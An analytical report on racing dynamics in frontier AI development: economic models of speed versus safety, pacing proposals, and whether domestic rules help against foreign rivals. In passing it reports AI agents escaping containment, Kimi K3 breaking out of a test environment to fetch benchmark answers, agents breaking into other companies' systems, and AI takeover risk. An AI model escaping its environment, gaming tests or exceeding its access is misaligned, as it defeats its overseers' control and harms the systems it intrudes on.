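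*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

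They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. An executive can therefore sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. A rule that binds every firm would ease the pressure to keep up.

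One result suggests that a simple cap on computing power could increase the risk when few firms are competing. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

### Gan's model of three companies

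*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between three equal companies. It runs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At that pace, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which here mainly means a loss of control. Gan takes both figures from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They are judgments made for a scenario, not measurements.

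In the model, some risk builds up every month that a powerful AI system is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Knowledge from safety research reduces both. A delay gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the use of existing systems. It lowers total risk only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer use increases it.

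A company in the race accepts one more month of delay only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. It settles at the speed where the two sides are equal:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three companies |
|---|---|---|
| V | The danger that one more month of delay removes | 8.3% at racing speed |
| N | Number of companies | 3 |
| r | What a company loses each month by receiving its money later | 0.25% |
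| κ (kappa) | How much each month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the market | 0.075 |
| π | The winner's prize as a share of everything the companies stand to gain (not 3.14) | 0.5 |

When κ is 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. A company one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals would win 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level.

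Arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a company, made up of 0.25% from getting its money sooner and 2.5% from being more likely to win the prize. But the company counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two-thirds of the loss would fall on its rivals. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay removes at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The formula gives the same answer, since Nr is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, for a total of 8.25%.

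Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together, so none loses its place, and the rule accounts for the danger to all three. Delay then costs them only the 0.25% lost by receiving money later, so they should keep delaying until another month of delay would reduce the danger by less than that. This threshold is 33 times lower than in the race.

V measures cumulative hazard, which is not quite the same as percentage points of risk. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Subtracting 0.083 and converting back gives a risk of about 73%. At racing speed, a month's delay by all three companies would therefore cut the risk by roughly two percentage points, but each company refuses the delay.

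### What slows the race in the model

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One of the three slows to the common-rule speed | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All three raise safety research from 5% to 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
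| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Three race, but each bears all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| Three race, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule lengthens the period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk from 75% to 6%. Gan chooses the rule's speed to maximise the companies' combined value, leaving out customers and the public. On these figures, the companies would be far better off if a rule forced them all to slow down.

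The 6% risk depends on being able to wait almost six years. If a rule could delay arrival by at most a year, because a foreign competitor might otherwise catch up, the risk would be 47%. That is still well below 75%, but a much weaker result than the one in Gan's abstract.

When one company slows down alone, the risk falls only to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Its rivals do slow down a little, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also expect rivals to slow down in response to a convincing commitment. In Gan's model, however, rivals could respond to modest restraint by speeding up if the prize were smaller. Both models assume that the company can't quietly abandon its restraint, a guarantee no AI company has offered.

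Companies offset part of the benefit of extra safety research by going faster, because safer models make speed less dangerous. If all three companies raise safety research from 5% of their computing power to 25%, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers. The risk falls to 53.6%, whereas the same share for safety research under a common rule would reduce it to 4.1%.

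This is the Peltzman effect. It is more plausible here than among drivers wearing seat belts because AI companies are competing for a prize, but it cancels only part of the benefit. Gan also considers a case where safety research is 25% more productive, an improvement a good AI safety institute might aim for. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

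In the model, the risk falls to 33% when each company bears all the danger from its own research, much as it would under perfect liability between the companies. This is a considerably larger reduction than the extra safety research achieves. But courts could not make anyone pay after a catastrophe of this size, so the figure shows how much the hazard externality matters in the model, not what lawsuits could achieve.

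#### A lower starting risk

Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25%, a forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. The common rule then cuts the risk to 3.8%. A month's delay removes less danger, 1.7% instead of 8.3%, but this is still almost seven times the threshold under a common rule.

The reason for racing changes more with the starting risk than the benefit of stopping does. Removing the competition for the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule when the starting risk is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because the two causes of racing multiply each other. If the companies first have to bear all the danger from their own research, removing the competition accounts for only 39% of the gap at the higher starting risk and 20% at the lower.

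Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe, but these don't assume a race at full speed. If the starting risk is below about 12%, the model can explain why companies spend half their computing power on capability without assuming a prize for winning. With a starting risk of 10%, a month's delay at that speed removes 0.63% of hazard, which is more than the 0.25% needed to justify the delay under a common rule. A company that counts only a third of the danger would see a reduction of just 0.21% and refuse the delay, even if speed had no effect on who won. The argument for slowing down together therefore holds even for people who think catastrophe is unlikely.

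#### Open publication

Gan finds that if all companies published their capability findings at once, they would slow to the speed a common rule would set, even without a speed limit. No company could get ahead by moving faster. Each company's research would also advance its rivals, bringing the danger and the profits closer for everyone in equal proportion, so the company would weigh the two as the whole industry would.

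The claim that publication would slow companies down seems to contradict Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's report on automated research, which was that the details could speed up other developers. Both can be right, because a company that publishes its methods alone helps rivals who keep theirs secret, and the slowdown comes only if everyone publishes everything immediately. Gan accepts that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. Publication would also help criminals, and the model largely leaves out misuse. Given these limits, the model would be a poor basis for policy on its own.

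#### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the Accord of September 2026 and concludes that it will not slow the race. The Accord calls for controls and audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed, so the gain from going faster stays the same. Making the four layers of control compulsory wouldn't change that. The audits could still lower the risk by leading companies to do more or better safety work. The 53.6% figure is a rough guide to how much that might help, though the Accord doesn't require any company to multiply its safety research by five.

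### Do the assumptions hold?

Gan assumes that AI companies spend half their computing power on capability research, calculates how much of that share can be explained by impatience and the hazard externality, and sets κ so that competition for the prize explains the rest. The model therefore provides no evidence that competition drives these companies. If executives hurry for some other reason, such as a belief that the world is safer with them in the lead, that is counted as competition too. A rule that applied to every company might still slow such executives down, but they would fight harder to avoid it.

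The results are sensitive to the size of the prize. If the prize is a quarter of what the companies stand to gain instead of half, and κ stays the same, they spend only 8% of their computing power on capability and the risk of racing is 49%. The spending figures are also guesses, though one company's accounts offer a rough check. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers. The racing model assumes 55%, so companies may be putting more into research than Gan supposes, although the accounts don't separate capability from safety.

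Computing power also doubles every six months in the model, whatever the companies do. After 69 months they have about 2,900 times as much as they started with, which is how they finish by then while spending almost nothing on capability. Investors might not pay for that growth if AI systems stopped improving.

The most important assumption is that researchers would use the extra time well. If safety research taught them nothing, a delay would only prolong the danger, and neither a racing company nor whoever set a common rule would choose one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. Amodei believes researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly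 reduce the risk. The containment failures of 2026 support the first of these claims, because they gave companies real misbehaviour to study. It is unknown whether a year of such work would solve the problem.

Finally, each company in the model picks one speed and keeps to it. Real companies can react to what they see, as OpenAI did when it stopped training for over a week after an agent escaped. Companies might slow down in time without a rule if small failures reliably came before large ones, and if companies could tell when they had reached the last warning before a large failure.

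Gan varies most of these inputs, and the common rule carries less risk than racing in every case the paper reports. The direction of this result is more credible than any of the percentages, and the simpler models give results in the same direction.

### Four ways to limit speed

The AI Futures Project proposed four options in August 2026, after more than a thousand employees of AI companies had called for tools to pace development. It would introduce the options roughly in order, but would use only one of the second and third.

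1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to make them use all their computing power to serve customers. The group sees a pause as a stopgap.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** A company might have to devote 70% to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for capability. It would publish the safety work, so that it gained no advantage by passing off capability research as safety.
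3. **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use a model to help build its successors only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The public would then usually get a model before it began to speed up research inside the company.
4. **A ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors with an employee's access estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government forbids it to exceed a limit.

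Gan's figures give a rough idea of the second option. If every company cut capability research to 5% and left safety research alone, the period would last about 33 months and the risk would be 40%. The extra safety research should lower the risk further. In a separate calculation in Gan's paper on safety research, the computing power comes from customers instead, and the timetable for new capabilities stays the same. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%. A rule about safety spending can therefore reduce the risk considerably if it stops companies from speeding up in response.

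The AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling in principle, because the other options slow everything equally. A fixed share of computing power adds most of its extra time early on, when models are less dangerous. A ceiling would let a company move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety, and would reward it for choosing a safer but less efficient design. In the group's worked example, a ceiling backed by safety cases cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The 40% is the combined risk from three companies that each run an average risk of about 1% a month for 17 months.

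The group admits that this is an enormous danger to permit. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The group also doubts that the ceiling would work. Nobody may be able to estimate such risks accurately, and companies will press the assessors for low estimates. A bad version of the ceiling could displace simpler rules that are harder to cheat. An official who disliked a company could punish it with a harsh estimate, and nobody could prove the bias. A rule about computing power treats every company alike, and breaches are easier to see.

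So the 40% is not evidence that safety cases work. Gan's model also uses it to set how quickly safety research reduces danger, so the two sources can't confirm each other.

Timing is another difficulty. The AI Futures Project believes the American government could require pacing almost immediately. A commenter on its post replied that no statute mentions limits on computing power or capability, and that a new law with working rules would take four to six years. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The group forecasts fully automated coding between 2027 and 2030, so rules that took four to six years would probably arrive too late. In the meantime, a president might rely on informal pressure, as officials did with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but a company could challenge that in court.

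### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a law that would combine testing with limits on speed. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises the principles. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever a model starts training or internal use, as well as before release. The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A new model would have to wait before it could help improve the next one, and companies could not train or deploy models past certain levels of capability without matching progress on safety.

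The first three principles resemble existing laws and the Accord but are much stronger. In Gan's terms, only the waiting period and the capability thresholds directly affect speed, although the power to block training could too. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a milder form of the AI Futures Project's third option, for which the group suggested nine months.

If a company trains a new frontier model every four months, about four will appear during an 18-month race. A 90-day wait for each model could add at most a year to the race in total, and a 14-day wait could add at most eight weeks. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers would keep working with the previous model.

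Anthropic has adopted a wait of fourteen days for itself, but Amodei, its CEO, wants one several times longer if it binds every company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. We would expect this from the racing models, since his beliefs about the danger are the same in both cases.

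Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses. But if one company did the same during the race that Gan describes, and its rivals didn't react, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 74%.

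Critics doubt that Anthropic should set the terms of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A limit that binds every company equally tends to preserve their current ranking, which suits the leader. But it would also reduce the danger in Gan's model, so a self-interested motive does not make the proposal wrong. Anthropic tries to stay ahead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that staying ahead also makes them hurry.

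OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies voluntarily adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own figures, but wrote that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit on loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its models considerably more capable. Such pledges are also unstable in Gan's model, because each company would gain by breaking a pledge that the others kept.

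*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. If they mean it, the companies' opposition is no longer the main obstacle to a common limit.

### What removal would do to the race

The existing laws in California, New York and the EU work more like the Accord than a common rule, because none of them limits how fast companies can develop AI. In Gan's model, repealing such a law loses whatever safety effort it had produced. If the law had led every company to double its safety research from 5% to 10% of computing power, repeal would raise the risk from 67.5% back to 75%. There is no evidence that any existing law has had so large an effect.

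In the model, failing to pass a speed limit raises the risk by 69 percentage points if the limit could last for years, but by 28 if it could delay AI by only a year. The advantage of a speed limit over audits therefore depends heavily on how long the delay could last. A fivefold increase in safety research lowers the risk by about 21 points, three-quarters of what the one-year limit achieves. Someone who doubts that a country could hold back for longer than a year should therefore value strong safety requirements almost as highly as a speed limit, provided the requirements change what companies spend.

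Removing the weaker institutions could also make a speed limit impossible later. A company that secretly broke a common rule would have an even better chance of winning, so somebody has to check how each company uses its computing power. All four of the AI Futures Project's options rely on outsiders who can see inside the companies. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in a 2026 model that Gan describes, find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Racing to the Precipice* warns that information intensifies a race, but this applies when nothing limits speed and companies hurry because they know a rival is close behind. Under a common limit, the same knowledge reassures each company that the others are complying.

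Companies may not be able to take over the government's role in slowing AI development, even if they want to. An agreement between competitors to slow development could break competition law, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American officials judge joint work on standards case by case, and Gan does not claim that exempting agreements to slow development would be harmless. If a government stopped overseeing AI but kept enforcing competition law, companies could be free to race but unsure whether they could legally agree to stop.

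## Whether domestic rules help when foreign developers are not bound

A US rule that limits the speed of AI development or requires testing binds only the companies that American law can reach. Opponents argue that such rules can therefore increase the danger. If careful developers obey and slow down, they say, a less careful or hostile developer abroad could build the first extremely powerful AI, and would be more likely to lose control of it or abuse it. The rival they have in mind is usually China. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes as a typical remark.

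The argument that domestic rules increase danger by helping a foreign rival win has four premises: the rules slow domestic developers enough to matter, the rival is close enough to overtake them, the rival would be less safe, and a domestic lead makes the world safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the American leader has a 90% chance of winning the race and, if it wins, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careless rival has the remaining 10% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is 12%. A rule that cuts the leader's risk to 8% reduces the total unless it also raises the rival's chance of winning from 10% to more than 18%.

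| Invented case | Leader's risk with the rule | Rival's risk | Rival's chance of winning at which the rule stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rule, careless rival | 8% | 30% | 18% |
| Weak rule, careless rival | 9.8% | 30% | 11% |
| Effective rule, slightly careless rival | 8% | 15% | 36% |
| Effective rule, rival as careful as the leader was | 8% | 10% | Never |

A rule that does little for safety therefore has to cost almost no speed. An effective rule can cost a good deal.

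### What the rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal bill proposed by Dean Ball. METR and Apollo Research already tested models for catastrophic abilities, on budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that a large company would spend $25 million on the same work and at least $25 billion on training a next-generation model, so testing would equal about 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be the next demands.

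Alexander estimated that America has ten times China's computing power, an advantage worth one to two years of progress. A 2% cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. By the same conversion, this is a delay of three to six days, because a 2% change is less than a hundredth of a tenfold change on a logarithmic scale.

Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on Strange Loop Canon, that rules cause "coordination friction" throughout an organisation. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, he wrote, but the department slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Alexander answered in the comments that he had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover this, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan was willing to accept 1% to 2% as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but he thought friction limited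 how fast a company could move, so it couldn't be treated like a tax.

Neither of them had measured the friction. Facebook's lawyers deal with much more than safety, so the number of them is weak evidence of the effect of a testing requirement. But the dispute matters more than Alexander acknowledges. If the true cost were 20%, the same conversion would give a delay of one to two months, which is a third to two-thirds of a three-month lead but only a small part of a lead of one or two years.

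His estimate also covers only mild rules. SB 53 adds little burden for the leading developers because they already did most of what it requires. Stronger measures would burden them more. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and Amodei's proposed waiting period is 60 to 90 days for each model. Alexander sets aside a full pause because most of its supporters want China to pause too.

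Krishnan also worries that rules accumulate, as he thinks they did in finance after 2008. Alexander expects the opposite, because a small disaster could provoke much harsher laws than the ones that might have prevented it. Both are guesses about politics. Krishnan and Alexander come closer to agreeing about laws that regulate the use of AI by schools, hospitals and small firms, such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. Alexander thinks those could set America back more in the race, because China hopes to win by putting AI to work faster.

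### How close the rivals are

Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so researchers can measure how far behind they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

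Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models an average of about four months behind closed ones across general measures. The gap in hacking was wider. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

These figures may make the rivals look closer than they are. American companies have stronger models they have not released, and those are the models that would speed up their research. Following is also easier than leading, since a follower knows what is possible and can often learn how the leader did it.

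China would probably need more computing power to overtake the United States, and it is much further behind in that. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress projection that the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips, the United States would add only about twice as much. These are forecasts from 2025, but they differ so much that the decision on chip exports matters far more to the race than a 2% cost. Enforcement of export controls is also imperfect. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

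So the second premise is partly right. China is close enough to have similar abilities within months, but it would need more chips, or a long American delay, to pass the United States and stay ahead.

### How careful the rivals are

The best evidence on a Chinese model comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never produced an attack that would let someone run their own code on the target, while the most capable American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

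In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once it had been given access to the network.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. K3's safeguards stayed on but did not stop it. K3 was less dangerous than the American models at that point because it was less capable, and Moonshot's precautions contributed little.

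Moonshot removed hacking material from the text and practice tasks used to train its next model, K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want open weights to push the limits of what AI could do in cyberattacks. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of tasks, while a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open Chinese model, scored 85.7%, so an attacker could download a stronger model than K3.1 Pro.

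Chinese developers also face some regulation. A week before the K3.1 Pro announcement, Beijing proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. Abiri notes that Chinese rules already require security assessments of public AI services, although these mostly cover political content. The EU's AI Act also applies to Chinese companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe.

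The third premise has some support on misuse, mainly because Chinese companies publish weights that nobody can monitor or withdraw. It has much less support on loss of control. K3 broke out of a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin notes, but American agents broke into other companies' systems during the same summer. None of this evidence shows whether Moonshot or OpenAI would be better at controlling a far more capable model, and the argument for deregulation depends heavily on that comparison.

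### Whether a lead buys safety

A lead in AI development improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. A company three months ahead of its rivals could use those months to test and repair a dangerous model, but it would then lose its lead. No American company can easily do this while its domestic competitors carry on, so using a national lead for safety work would probably require a rule or an agreement that covers all of them. Someone who opposes every such rule to protect the lead has no obvious way to use it for safety.

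A lead might be valuable for other reasons. Some people fear what an authoritarian government would do with the strongest AI even if it kept full control of it. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's warning of a "much darker Chinese vision" and replies that China is not going to invade and topple the United States. The value of a lead also depends largely on how unusual AI turns out to be. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that nobody gained lasting power by being first with electricity. Being first would matter far more if AI could rapidly improve itself, but the danger of losing control of it would also be greater, so it is hard to expect a decisive advantage from being first and dismiss that danger.

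#### Abiri's case against deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of dropping safeguards to win the AI race. He argues that the policy fails even at its own goal of national security.

He first argues that a lead can't last. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although private investment in American AI was almost twelve times China's. He attributes this to falling training costs, published models and researchers changing employers. He also argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, as he thinks environmental standards did for electric cars. He expects deregulation to make countries less secure by spreading tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and by encouraging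 companies to deploy systems they can't control.

Abiri sees the same deregulation in China, where the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. He argues that each government's deregulation gives the other a reason to follow, which leaves both less safe.

The people Abiri criticises have some good replies. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI takes over AI research, and chatbot rankings from early 2025 can't rule that out. His environmental comparison is also weak, because carmakers had decades to adapt and were not competing for an advantage that the first to gain it might keep. And if AI capabilities spread within months whatever governments do, a domestic safety rule doesn't keep them from anyone for long either. Abiri can answer that a few months' delay still helps defenders, but that benefit is smaller than his essay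 suggests.

He is most persuasive about mild rules, which would slow development only a little. An opponent could accept everything he says about disclosure and testing and still reject a national limit on the pace of AI development.

### When rivals copy the leader

Rules in the United States may also slow developers they don't bind. If a Chinese company reaches each level of ability three months after an American one because it learns from the American model, a one-month delay in the United States delays both companies by a month, and the lead stays at three months. If the Chinese company works independently, the delay cuts the lead to two months. If half of its progress comes from copying, the delay slows it by about two weeks and cuts the lead to about two and a half months.

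Companies can copy competitors by reading published research, hiring their staff, stealing their weights or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The Trump administration has denounced China for reverse engineering American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking.

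Commentators disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on copying. Alexander wrote that advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen, while Krishnan saw little sign in late 2025 that espionage was driving Chinese work. Raschka found that major open-weight releases from 2024 to 2026 were mostly two to six months behind the leaders. We would expect such a lag if followers depended on leaders, but two groups improving independently at the same pace would also stay a fixed distance apart.

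Some safety rules should make copying harder. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Krishnan objects that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars. Still, most of the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had disclosed nothing about how they guarded their weights. Better security would preserve the American lead, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow China.

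### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think countries can't slow down together often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both are better off if neither races than if both do. An agreement to slow down then needs enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the danger of losing control can change the incentives to race. In its model, two countries each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. The winner gains W and the loser loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The winner then has a probability p of losing control of the AI, in which case each country loses D. If neither builds, both get zero.

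Building alone therefore yields (1 − p)W − pD. A country that expects the other to hold back should build only if this is above zero, which is true when p is below W ÷ (W + D). Take W as 10 and D as 90, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10%, and the payoffs on either side of it look like this:

| What the two countries do | Payoff if p is 5% | Payoff if p is 20% |
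|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| This country builds, the other holds back | +5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| This country holds back, the other builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5%, each country does better to build whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, but should build if it expects the other to build. Neither would gain by breaking an agreement, so the difficulty is convincing each side that the other is keeping it.

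The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country that builds alone can't lose. But the worse losing would be, the surer a country must be that the other will hold back before it does so itself. In the 20% case, it should hold back if it is at least 44% sure. If losing were twice as bad, it would need to be about 55% sure.

Whether domestic rules help depends on whether the race between countries is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that limits its own companies gives its rival an advantage, so strong limits make sense only if there is also enforcement abroad. In a trust dilemma, visible limits at home can make the rival more willing to hold back, if it can verify them. In that case, a government that abolished its rules and closed its safety institute would give its rival a reason to race.

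The model has limits. Which game leaders play depends on the probability they believe, so a president who puts it at 2% is playing a prisoner's dilemma even if the true figure is 20%. The two governments may also disagree, and one that sees a trust dilemma can't rely on one that doesn't. The model also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas actual rules slow development by days or months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily. This objection is serious in both games because nobody can trust a promise without a way to detect cheating in time.

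### What institutes add to agreements between states

An agreement to hold back AI development would need tests that both sides accept and a way to detect hidden training. Institutes can help most with the tests. The Kimi K3 assessment did not require the Chinese government's cooperation, because Moonshot was already offering the model to customers. The assessment also gave governments a measured gap to discuss instead of a rumour.

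The same method can't reveal a stronger model that a company uses only internally. Finding one would take inspectors inside companies or a way to track chips. Alexander thinks chips that report their location would help governments monitor an international pause, and would make smuggling harder in the meantime. An institute's staff could serve as inspectors, but nobody has given them the job of inspecting companies in other countries.

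Diplomacy has produced little so far. Abiri writes that the only binding commitment in the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit was to meet again. The international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common evaluation practice, according to UK AISI, but China is not a member. The American institute can also do little to reassure anyone while officials keep its findings on American models secret. Closing it would therefore do little immediate harm to diplomacy, but governments that later wanted an agreement would have fewer people able to check compliance.

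### Models already published abroad

No domestic law can recall weights that people around the world have downloaded. Users can remove the safeguards, run the model on their own machines and share copies, and the developer cannot see what they do or cut them off. Running such a model is also cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the Chinese GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

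A country could prohibit its businesses from hosting or using these models, but criminals would ignore the ban, and lawful users would lose systems they can run privately and adapt. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. Forbidding American companies to publish weights would achieve little by itself, because an attacker could choose China's Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi.

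Closing the safety institutes would weaken defences even against models that no domestic rule could have stopped, because the institutes' early test results help defenders prepare. An ability usually appears first in a closed American model, and UK AISI's figures suggest that defenders then have four to seven months before a model with similar hacking ability is free to download.

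## How safety rules and institutes could raise the risk

Some opponents of AI regulation think it would make a catastrophe more likely even if every developer in the world had to obey it. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments have the wrong incentives. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it. They have much stronger reasons to race for military AI and to protect organised groups such as copyright holders. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short stories posted online in 2023, describes how particular rules might go wrong.

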